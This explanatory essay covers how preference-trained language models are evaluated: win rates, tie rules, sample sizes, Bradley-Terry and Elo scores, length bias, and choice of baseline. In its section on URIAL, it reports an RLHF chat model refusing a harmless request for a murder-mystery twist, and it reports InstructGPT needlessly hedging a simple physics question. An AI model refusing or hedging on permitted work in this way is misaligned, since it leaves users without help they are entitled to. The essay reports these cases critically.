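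Recent papers differ on how to score draws. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, count a draw as half a win. They tested methods for choosing among 64 answers sampled from an SFT model. A language model compared the chosen answer with a reference answer twice, once in each order, and the pair counted as a draw if the two verdicts disagreed.

Huo and colleagues discard such pairs, but their formula also allows the judge to declare a tie:

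$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{all pairs}-\text{discarded pairs}}$$

Declared ties stay in the denominator, so they lower both models' win rates. If 10 of the 30 undecided pairs in the example were declared ties and 20 were flips, the new model's win rate would be 45 / 80, or 56 percent. The half-credit rule would still give 60 percent.

Zhang and colleagues report a "win score" for some of their tests. A model that matches the baseline scores 1.00 on this scale, rather than 50 percent. On the UltraFeedback data, their SFT model scored 0.64 and their own method scored 1.24.

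The choice of rule changes the headline figure a lot but hardly affects the strength of the evidence. If the two models were equally good, each of the 70 decided pairs would be like a coin toss, and the typical difference between wins and losses would be about √70, or 8.4. The actual difference is 20, about 2.4 times as large, whichever rule the testers use. A report is most useful when it gives all three counts, because readers can then work out any of the rates.

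### How many prompts are enough

A win rate is an estimate from a sample of prompts. If the comparisons are independent and there are no ties, its 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the win rate and $n$ the number of prompts. For a win rate of 56 percent on 800 prompts, the margin is about 3.4 points either way, so the plausible range runs from 52.6 to 59.4 percent. The new model is probably better. With only 200 prompts, the margin would be 6.9 points, and the same 56 percent would be compatible with no difference at all.

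To plan a test, researchers turn the question around and work out how many prompts they need to detect a given lead. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which requires about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

prompts if the true win rate is $p$.

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
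| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. Early tests against base models had win rates of 85 percent or more, so they needed very few prompts. Two good versions of the same model may differ by only a percentage point or two, and most human tests are too small to detect that.

Hosseini and colleagues used 100 prompts from each of three datasets. On Reddit summaries, their main method raised the SFT model's win rate against the reference answers from 62.9 to 73.5 percent. With one comparison per prompt, each figure would have a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so the improvement could be partly chance. Using the same prompts for both methods reduces the uncertainty somewhat. On the other two datasets, the improvement was almost 25 points, which is very unlikely to be chance.

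Comparing two win rates takes more data than comparing one win rate with 50 percent. Suppose two models win 56 and 60 percent of the time against the same baseline, each on 800 different prompts. The margin of error for the difference is 4.8 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be noise. Testers who want to know which model is better should compare the two directly.

The formula also assumes that each comparison adds new information, which isn't always true. For example, the pairs from one InstructGPT labeler's ranking were highly correlated. OpenAI's researchers discovered this when they shuffled all the pairs into one training set and the reward model overfit after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

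If 800 prompts in a test come from 80 customers with ten prompts each, and the results for any two prompts from the same customer have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as it would be if the results were independent. The margin on the 56 percent then grows from 3.4 to 5.8 points. OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per customer reduces this effect, but a careful tester would also account for the grouping by customer when calculating the margin.

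Papers use the "±" sign for different things. Stiennon and colleagues use it for one standard error, so a 95 percent margin is roughly twice the number they give. They report that labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 percent of the time, and that researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 percent of the time. The four-point difference is smaller than its standard error, so it is not good evidence that the labelers were more reliable than the researchers.

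### Bradley-Terry and Elo scores

A win rate describes two models. To put many models on one scale, testers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a score $s$ and assumes that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison, and a model that leads by 1 point has a 73 percent chance. Testers fit the scores by choosing the values that make the observed wins and losses most likely. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

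Reward models normally use the same formula for single answers. In training, the loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, as above. The loss is small when the reward model gives the preferred answer a much higher score. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

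In an example from Huo and colleagues, a reward model scores two answers to a prompt about what mitochondria do in a cell. The first answer briefly explains that they generate energy, and it scores 1.23. The second is long and wrongly describes them as making proteins, and it scores −0.92. The difference of 2.15 corresponds to a 90 percent chance that a person would prefer the first answer. Huo and colleagues point out that the scores don't show whether the second answer scored lower because of its error or its length.

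Elo scores use the same model with different units. To convert a win rate $p$ into a lead in Elo points, testers calculate

$$D=400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

InstructGPT's 85 percent win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Adding a good piece of text before GPT-3's prompt lowered that win rate to 71 percent, or about 155 points, cutting the lead almost in half.

Equal steps in win rate also aren't equal in Elo points. Going from 50 to 55 percent adds 35 points, while going from 90 to 95 percent adds 130. The same margin of error therefore covers more Elo points at high win rates. A margin of 3 percentage points is about 21 Elo points in either direction near 50 percent, but at 85 percent it spans about 263 to 346 points. As a result, differences between very high Elo scores often depend on a few lost comparisons.

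The conversion adds no information when only two models are compared. For more than two, it assumes that the odds multiply, which apparently didn't hold for InstructGPT, the SFT model and the FLAN model. The assumption also rules out circular preferences, which Hosseini and colleagues note can arise in a group even if each member's preferences are consistent.

### Correcting for length

Labelers often prefer longer answers, and preference training often makes answers longer, so a higher win rate may partly reflect length. Stiennon and colleagues restricted the human summaries to 24 to 48 tokens partly to limit this effect, but one summary could still be twice as long as another, and their preference-trained models learned to write longer ones.

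They therefore also estimated what the results would have been at equal length. One common way to do this is to fit the formula

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})}=a+b\,\log\frac{\text{length of new answer}}{\text{length of baseline answer}}$$

to the individual comparisons. The coefficient $b$ captures how much labelers favor longer answers. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and $a$ alone gives the corrected win rate.

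Correcting for length lowered the preference-trained models' win rate against the human summaries by about 5 points. Without the correction, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 65 percent would have been about 70, a difference of roughly 40 Elo points. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and the SFT model of the same size, so the uncorrected figures overstated the benefit of preference training by about half.

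Correcting for length can also change how models rank. In one of Zhang and colleagues' automated tests, two methods of selecting training data had win rates of 7.6 and 6.6 percent before the correction and 12.1 and 12.4 percent after it.

The corrected figure may not always be the right one. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and the preference-trained models had improved most on coverage. If labelers preferred those summaries because they contained more useful information, the correction removes some real quality along with the bias. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that the right length is part of the task and that any trade-off between brevity and coverage is somewhat arbitrary. For Reddit summaries, which exist to save the reader time, the corrected 65 percent seems fairer. For answers to medical questions, where an extra sentence might contain an important warning, the uncorrected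 figure could be closer to what users want.

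## Why is preference taken as the main signal of alignment?

Researchers chose human judges mainly because cheaper automated measures had stopped tracking what they cared about. They did so even though preference tests are slow and expensive, their results are easy to misread, and a program can score thousands of answers in minutes for almost nothing. Zhang and Ranganath later added a mathematical argument for the win rate, which is stronger than the practical arguments in some ways but narrower.

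### Automatic scores for summaries

The usual automatic score for a summary is ROUGE, which counts the words or short phrases it shares with a reference summary written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often their labelers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score. Labelers preferred it about 57 percent of the time when both summaries came from SFT models, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, when both came from preference-trained models.

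The team also tried log probability, which measures how likely an SFT model is to write a given summary. On pairs of summaries from preference-trained models, it matched labelers' choices at most 50 percent of the time, and using a larger SFT model did not reliably help. The team's reward models matched labelers' choices 62 percent of the time.

Some of ROUGE's decline may be due only to the pairs becoming harder to judge. Two summaries from a good model are often about equally good, and people probably disagree about them more. But the reward models still predicted people's preferences on such pairs better than chance, so those preferences were not random.

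A likely reason for the decline is that ROUGE measures resemblance to a reference summary. Resemblance is a useful measure while models write worse summaries than the reference, because a summary that gets closer to it usually gets better. By 2020, labelers preferred the trained models' summaries to the references most of the time, so resemblance was no longer a reliable measure of quality.

Word overlap also can't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. "My sister lied to my boyfriend" and "my boyfriend lied to my sister" contain exactly the same words. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on this kind of error by swapping the roles of the people in the reference summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2 percent of the time. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8 percent of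 the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 percent of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6 percent for the model and 76.4 percent for people.

ROUGE was also a poor guide for choosing among summaries. The team sampled several summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score from ROUGE or a reward model, a method called best-of-n. As they sampled more, the quality of the chosen summaries, as judged by labelers, peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

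Most of these results depend on treating the labelers' choices as correct, so they show that ROUGE doesn't predict preferences, but not that preferences are a better measure of quality. The role-swapping test is more convincing on this point, because a summary that confuses the liar with the victim is wrong whatever a labeler thinks of it.

### Benchmarks and customers' requests

Researchers usually compare models on public benchmarks, which consist of tasks that a program can grade, like most of those in FLAN and T0. Such tasks made up 18 percent of InstructGPT's customer prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent. Chat and rewriting, which also rarely have a single correct answer, added another 15 percent. A tester who relied on benchmarks would therefore have missed most of what customers were doing.

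Human preference and some benchmarks gave opposite rankings of InstructGPT and GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that reinforcement learning initially made the model worse than GPT-3 on several benchmarks of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text reduced these losses, but the final model still did worse on translation and two reading benchmarks. A tester who looked only at those three would have picked GPT-3, even though labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT.

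A score for a single quality can also favor a model that does very little. When OpenAI's researchers used prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, labelers rated the SFT model's outputs the least toxic but also liked them least overall. The researchers suspected that many of these outputs were very short or broken. An overall preference takes both toxicity and these failures into account, though it doesn't show how the labelers weighed them.

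The argument from real use depends on what people use models for, and these percentages describe OpenAI's customers before 2022. It has little force for tasks with clearly right and wrong answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that win rate and average score are then equivalent up to a constant factor. Suppose that a model is right 80 percent of the time, the baseline is right 60 percent of the time, and ties count as half a win. The win rate is

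$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.8-0.6)=0.6$$

so anyone who knows the two accuracies can calculate it without a judge. If a large share of users wanted code that a program could test, benchmarks would cover much more of real use. InstructGPT's benchmark losses also mattered to some people. A customer who mainly needed French translated might have been better off with GPT-3.

### What the user meant

Even when a task has a correct answer, someone first has to work out what the task is. Some of InstructGPT's prompts asked directly for a story about a frog. Others gave two frog stories and left the model to write a third, or gave only the beginning of a story. A program can't grade the result unless someone has written down what the user wanted. Because the customers hadn't done this, OpenAI's researchers relied on labelers to work it out.

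The labelers could guess wrong, since they saw only the prompt, not the product or conversation it came from. Many customers were also building products for other people, whose interests could differ from their own. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps people on its site as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

The paper also cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things a model could be aligned to, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. The InstructGPT team chose inferred intentions "for simplicity". A person's intentions can differ greatly from their interests. A student who asks for a finished essay probably intends to get one, but may benefit more from learning to write. A labeler who compares two essays will normally pick the better one, whether or not it helps the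 student learn.

This is a good argument for using human judgment, but not for head-to-head comparisons in particular. Labelers who rate answers one at a time can also infer what the user wanted, and users would know that better than labelers do.

### The win-rate theorem

Zhang and Ranganath start from a more limited question about what score a tester could give a model using only preference data, without adding assumptions of their own. Preference data consists of prompts, pairs of answers, and a record of which answer the judge preferred. Zhang and Ranganath set two conditions for such a score.

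The first, *preference-consistency*, covers the simplest possible case, with one prompt $x$, one answer $y$ that the model always gives, and one answer $y_0$ that the baseline always gives. The score must then be

$$h\big(p(\ell=1\mid x,y_0,y)\big)$$

where $p(\ell=1\mid x,y_0,y)$ is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer and $h$ is some strictly increasing function. In other words, a more strongly preferred answer must get a higher score. Without this condition, a model could score well by always giving the answer the judge likes less.

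The second, *prevalence-consistency*, requires the score of any mixture to be the weighted average of the scores of its parts. If a model acts like model 1 70 percent of the time and like model 2 the other 30 percent, its score must be 0.7 times model 1's score plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of baselines, so each answer counts in proportion to how often the model gives it.

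Zhang and Ranganath prove that a score meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(y_0\mid x)}\big[\,h\big(p(\ell=1\mid x,y_0,y)\big)\,\big]$$

They call this the *h-win rate*. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, it is the ordinary win rate.

The proof breaks each model into parts that always give the same answer. Suppose that, for one prompt, the model writes answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, while the baseline writes C 60 percent of the time and D 40 percent of the time. The model is a mixture of one that always writes A and one that always writes B, so the second condition splits its score into two parts. Splitting the baseline in the same way leaves four cases, each with one answer against one other. The first condition fixes the score in each case, which gives

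$$0.42\,h(p_{AC})+0.28\,h(p_{AD})+0.18\,h(p_{BC})+0.12\,h(p_{BD})$$

where $p_{AC}$ is the probability that the judge prefers A to C, and so on. If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the ordinary win rate is 0.66. The same steps work for any number of answers and prompts. The proof covers discrete distributions, which is enough for language models because they write in tokens.

The proof is short because the conditions are already close to the result. The first is hard to dispute. The second is more debatable because it rules out any score that isn't an average. For example, a hospital might reasonably judge a chatbot by its worst answer in a thousand, which the condition doesn't allow. Averaging also gives no credit for variety, so against a fixed baseline, a model can always get the highest possible score by giving every user the same most-preferred story.

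The theorem also leaves open the choice of baseline and the choice of $h$, and the choice of $h$ can change which model wins. Suppose the judge prefers model A to the baseline with probability 0.65 on every prompt, and prefers model B to the baseline with probability 0.99 on a third of the prompts and 0.45 on the rest. Model A has the higher ordinary win rate, 65 percent to 63 percent. But if $h$ is the logit (the logarithm of the odds), A scores 0.62 and B scores 1.40, because the logit gives much more weight to near-certain wins. Zhang and Ranganath regard different choices of $h$ as different priorities and don't single out one as correct.

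### Average reward

The theorem seems to rule out average reward, which is the mean score that a reward model gives to a model's answers. In fact, average reward is a kind of win rate if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The log odds of a win are then the difference between the two answers' rewards, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{logit}\,p(\ell=1\mid x,y_0,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_0)\big]$$

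The last term depends only on the prompts and the baseline, so it is the same for every model in the test. Average reward therefore ranks the models in the same order as the logit version of the win rate.

Real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose judges prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of each pair, the best-fitting rewards are the same for all three answers. A model that always writes A then has the same average reward as one that always writes C. But against a baseline that always writes B, the model that writes A wins 67 percent of the time and the model that writes C wins 33 percent.

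Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in such cases, standard training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the real preferences, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Two developers could therefore use the same judges but get different rewards if they collected different pairs. Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model always fits if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. A developer can arrange this by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. Bradley-Terry is not guaranteed to fit when people compare two answers from the same model.

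Zhang and Ranganath's experiments suggest that the assumption can reduce accuracy somewhat. They compared a Bradley-Terry reward model, which scores each answer separately, with a model that reads both answers together. On the OpenAssistant data, in which all the answers to a prompt have a single overall ranking, the reward model predicted preferences slightly more accurately (82.8 percent versus 80.5 percent). On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it was less accurate (81.4 percent versus 85.2 percent). The "true" preferences in both cases came from another language model trained on the same data, so the gaps could be different for human judges.

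*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that testers can estimate a win rate from recorded comparisons without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. They only need to be able to estimate preferences for the kinds of pairs the two models would produce.

Sriraman and Block raise a more basic doubt about average reward. If we only observe which of two answers people prefer, it's unclear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order it puts answers in. The choice between average reward and win rate also matters for research on training methods. An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues used average true reward and found best-of-n suboptimal. Sriraman and Block use win rate and prove that best-of-n is optimal if the number of samples is well chosen. The two results don't formally contradict each other, because the analyses also make different assumptions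 about the reward model's errors.

But Sriraman and Block also show that a reward model can order pairs of answers accurately and still lead to a large loss in average true reward. Suppose one chatbot usually gives slightly clearer medical advice than another but occasionally recommends a fatal dose. It could win most comparisons and still do far more harm. If true rewards exist, a win rate may not reflect how much worse a model's answers are in the comparisons it loses.

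### Ranking accuracy

Another rival measure, *ranking accuracy*, is the share of pairs in a preference dataset for which the model assigns at least as high a probability to the preferred answer as to the other one. It is easy to compute because the dataset already contains the answers and judgments, so the model doesn't have to write anything. It also seems to test directly whether the model has learned the preferences.

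In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most open preference-trained models scored below 60 percent on common datasets. On one dataset, four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, scored only 40 to 42 percent. This is partly because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers, which people often prefer, tend to have lower probabilities. Adjusting for length raised those scores to 53 or 54 percent. Perfect training on perfect data would have produced unadjusted scores of 93 to 99 percent at the median of the KL penalties the researchers considered.

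To see why the scores were so low, Chen and colleagues followed individual pairs during DPO training. They found that DPO mostly widened the gap in pairs that the SFT model already ranked correctly. When the model reached its lowest loss on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it initially ranked incorrectly.

They also derived how far the loss on a pair must fall before the ranking flips. If $c$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the SFT model's probability for the worse answer and its probability for the better one, the loss must fall to

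$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

or lower. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=10$, it must fall to 0.31, and with $c=50$, to 0.007. Such values of $c$ are not extreme for long texts. For two answers of 200 tokens, $c=10$ means that the SFT model favors the worse one by only about 5 percent per token. DPO can therefore reduce its loss a great deal without changing many rankings.

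Ranking accuracy is only loosely linked to the quality of a model's answers. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge its answers to 500 prompts at various stages of training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. The experiment used only one training dataset and an automated judge, so the turning point may well differ in other settings. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy only to study how training works and don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

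Zhang and Ranganath's second condition explains how the two measures can differ. Ranking accuracy is calculated from the answers in a dataset, which may not be the ones the model tends to give. Suppose the dataset contains a good answer and a mediocre one, and the model gives them with probabilities of 1.5 and 0.5 percent. It ranks them correctly, so its ranking accuracy is 100 percent. But 98 percent of the time it writes a third answer, which isn't in the dataset and could be terrible. The DPO loss has a similar weakness, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend using other metrics, such as the win rate, to choose which version of a DPO model to keep.

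### Preferences taken as given

Zhang and Ranganath's main reservation is that methods that optimize the win rate directly are hard to train. In theory these methods should work best, but they often did worse than expected in the paper's experiments. One won between 42 and 69 percent of comparisons with the original model as the strength of the KL penalty varied, with no clear pattern. RLHF didn't improve when Zhang and Ranganath replaced its learned reward model with the true preferences. How well the optimization had gone predicted the final win rate better than the choice of $h$, the penalty or the source of the preferences. They conclude that in theory RLHF is better than DPO, which is better than imitating preferred answers, but that imitation is the easiest to optimize and RLHF the hardest.

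A larger limitation is that the theorem takes the judge's preferences as given, whatever they are. It also applies to the 2019 labelers who favored copied summaries, and a score that meets both conditions for them would favor copying too.

When InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. OpenAI's researchers suspected that this hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. If so, the labelers were recording the preferences they had been asked for, and hedged answers would have a higher win rate even if the person asking only wanted to know that the pumpkin would be destroyed.

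Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to what a tester can conclude from "preference data alone", although they write in their subtitle that everything in preference learning should be understood through win rate. Testers often have other information, such as whether the dates in a biography are right, whether a program runs, or whether a patient got better after following the advice. The theorem gives them no reason to ignore such facts when they conflict with the judge's preference.

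## How much does the result depend on the baseline?

The baseline in a preference test determines which other explanations for a win the tester can rule out. In a drug trial, likewise, a new painkiller can beat a placebo and still be no better than aspirin. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem leaves the choice of baseline open, and a tester can get a high win rate by choosing a weak one.

### Base models with better prompts

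InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 fell from 85 to 71 percent when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a *few-shot prompt*, which is text that shows the model a few tasks with good answers before the real request. The prompt did not change GPT-3 itself, so 14 of the 35 points by which InstructGPT had exceeded an even score apparently came from cases where GPT-3 did not treat the input as a task to complete. The researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prompt. A longer search might have found a better one, so even 71 percent may slightly overstate the benefit of training.

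Customers had written the test requests for models that follow instructions, which gave those models an advantage that a better prompt for GPT-3 doesn't remove. OpenAI's second test used requests written for GPT-3, which favored GPT-3 instead, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the results hardly changed.

By the end of 2023, both base models and prompts had become much better. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how often a tuned model's words differ from its base model's. They took answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained with both written examples and RLHF, and compared each token with the base model's predictions. The chat model's token was the base model's most likely next token in 77.7 percent of cases and among its three most likely in 92.2 percent. Most of the remaining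 tokens were matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

These figures make the two models look more alike than they are. At each step, the base model works from the chat model's answer so far, and an answer that has begun well is easy to continue. A few early tokens can also determine the rest of the answer, as when "sorry" opens a refusal.

Still, the finding suggested that a base model might need little more than a good start. The team's method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens of text before each request, consisting of general instructions for an assistant and three sample exchanges. The sample answers greet the user and, where it suits the question, set out numbered points. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated their safety. The average ratings were:

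| Base model | Plain prompt | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

People also directly compared answers to 100 of the prompts. They preferred the prompted Llama 2 70B to its RLHF version 16.5 percent of the time and the RLHF version 8.4 percent of the time, and called the other 75.1 percent ties. Counting ties as half a win gives the base model a win rate of 54 percent, and discarding them gives 66 percent. With so few decided pairs, neither figure is good evidence that the base model was better. The ties are more informative, because they mean that people usually couldn't choose between the RLHF model and a base model prompted with only three examples.

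The rating scheme somewhat favored URIAL, whose instructions ask for well-structured, detailed and engaging answers. These closely match three of the six qualities that the language models rated. In one published case, a user wants a creative twist for a murder mystery. The RLHF version of Llama 2 70B refuses on the grounds that murder mysteries might cause distress. The prompted base model offers ten twists, and GPT-4 gives it full marks for depth, although six of the twists just make the killer someone unexpected. The base model deserved to win that comparison, but mostly because the RLHF model had been trained to be far too cautious.

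Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The tuned version had the higher average score in all nine pairs, and the gap was large for the best models. Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after Meta's tuning. GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI lets some researchers use, scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.99.

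Much of the gap arose in the second turn. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first request, only a point behind the tuned version, but 5.04 on the follow-up, where the tuned version scored 9.03. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the base models did badly because URIAL's examples all stop after one answer. When they extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding many more examples helped until scores leveled off after 10 to 30.

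They also found that URIAL's results depended a good deal on generation settings. At a temperature of 0, with a penalty for repeating tokens, one version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures, the plain base model did much worse, while the tuned model hardly changed. A tester who runs both models at a temperature of 1 will therefore report a larger win for tuning than one who runs both at 0. Both results are valid, since reliability at any temperature is a real benefit of tuning, though a different one from better answers.

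### SFT models with better examples

An SFT model can also be a weak opponent, because it is only as good as the answers it imitates. Around 2023, many developers of open models fine-tuned them on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then trained them on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step brought large gains, which could have come from preference learning or simply from using GPT-4 as the source.

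Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated the two explanations. They took one set of requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and trained several base models on it in three ways:

- *Weak teacher*: the model imitates GPT-3.5's answers to all the requests.
- *Weak teacher plus feedback*: the model imitates GPT-3.5 on 10 percent of the requests, then learns by DPO from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90 percent.
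- *Strong teacher*: the model imitates GPT-4's answers to all the requests.

The 10 percent was enough for the imitation stage. In a trial with Llama 7B, more examples from the same source had improved the model very little. The team scored the finished models with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline. The baseline here was text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

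Training on feedback from GPT-4 raised the win rate by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses, except for Llama 7B, which gained much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses matched or beat the feedback method for every base model. Adding GPT-4's feedback after that fine-tuning brought little or no further gain. The same pattern appeared when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4. Most of the apparent benefit of preferences came from comparing against models fine-tuned on a weaker model's responses.

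The test gave training on feedback an advantage, because GPT-4 judged the final answers with the same instructions it had followed when labeling the training pairs. It may also have given imitation an advantage, since GPT-4 might rate answers in its own style more highly. Switching to Claude doesn't remove this second problem, because Claude then judged models trained to imitate it.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a likely cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers center on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. A student that imitates the teacher ends up with better answers on average than one that learns from 500,000 comparisons of its own answers. Comparisons only show which of the student's answers is better, and this student almost never produces a very good one. If it sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile,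 feedback could make it better than the teacher.

They warn against applying their result to human feedback, where the gains over SFT are well documented. A language model can write an answer about as easily as it can judge two, and often with less compute, because judging requires it to read both. People find judging much easier than writing. A labeler paid to write hundreds of answers may keep them short or may not know the subject well, but can still recognize and prefer a detailed, informed answer. Human labelers are in effect weak teachers and strong critics, much like GPT-3.5 as the teacher paired with GPT-4 as the critic.

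If that is right, InstructGPT's 73.4 percent win rate over its SFT model partly reflects the gap between the responses labelers wrote and the ones they preferred. The win is still real, and in 2022, when OpenAI had no GPT-4 to imitate, learning from comparisons was a good way around the limits of its labelers' writing. But the win would have been smaller if the labelers had been better writers.

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford one control for Reddit summaries, an SFT model trained on examples that cost as much as the preference comparisons. InstructGPT also lacked this control. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, while labelers ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Judging by the trial with Llama 7B, more examples of the same kind may not have helped much, so a fair control would probably need better examples for the same money.

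### The case for a thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) went furthest in this direction in *LIMA*, fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples with no preference training. Of these, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, where users had voted for the best answers or moderators had cleaned up the content. The researchers wrote another 200 in a uniform, helpful tone and took the last 50 from a public collection of tasks.

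Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other models, and could say that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65 percent of cases, Google's Bard's in 58 percent, Claude's in 46 percent and GPT-4's in 43 percent. These four models had been trained on human or AI feedback or were finished commercial products.

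LIMA's percentages include ties, so they are not win rates in the usual sense. GPT-4's answer was strictly better than LIMA's in 57 percent of cases, so GPT-4 clearly won. LIMA came out ahead of text-davinci-003, whose answer was better in only 35 percent of cases.

These comparisons don't isolate preference training, because the opponents came from different base models. LIMA may have beaten text-davinci-003 partly because LLaMA 65B was a better starting point. Only Alpaca 65B, an SFT model trained on 52,000 examples, had the same base as LIMA, and crowdworkers preferred LIMA to it. That is good evidence that the quality of examples matters more than their number. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers instead of filtered ones lowered helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale.

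Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns almost everything in its original training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. The experiment would support this more strongly if they had also given LIMA preference training and found no improvement. LIMA also did worse on safety than on helpfulness. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Thirteen safety examples in training were apparently too few, and an overall preference score across 300 prompts would barely reflect this weakness.

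LIMA's main lesson for testers is that SFT models vary widely in strength. A 70 percent win rate against a model like LIMA is a much stronger result than the same rate against a model trained on hastily written examples.

### Human and AI feedback against a common opponent

The choice of baseline also matters when researchers compare two training methods. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the same procedure using preferences from a language model (RLAIF). Human judges preferred the RLAIF model to the SFT baseline in 71 percent of comparisons on summaries and 63 percent on helpful dialogue, and they preferred the RLHF model to it in 73 and 64 percent. When the judges compared the two trained models directly, they chose each equally often.

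Both methods can beat the SFT model and still tie with each other, because their win rates against it are similar, at 71 and 73 percent. If the odds multiply, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model, the AI-feedback model should win about 48 percent of summary comparisons between the two methods, which is too close to 50 for most human tests to detect a difference.

Equal win rates against a baseline don't guarantee a tie, however. Suppose that a perfectly consistent judge would rate three models' answers as follows:

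| | Model A | Model B | SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 70 prompts | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| On 30 prompts | 4 | 3 | 5 |

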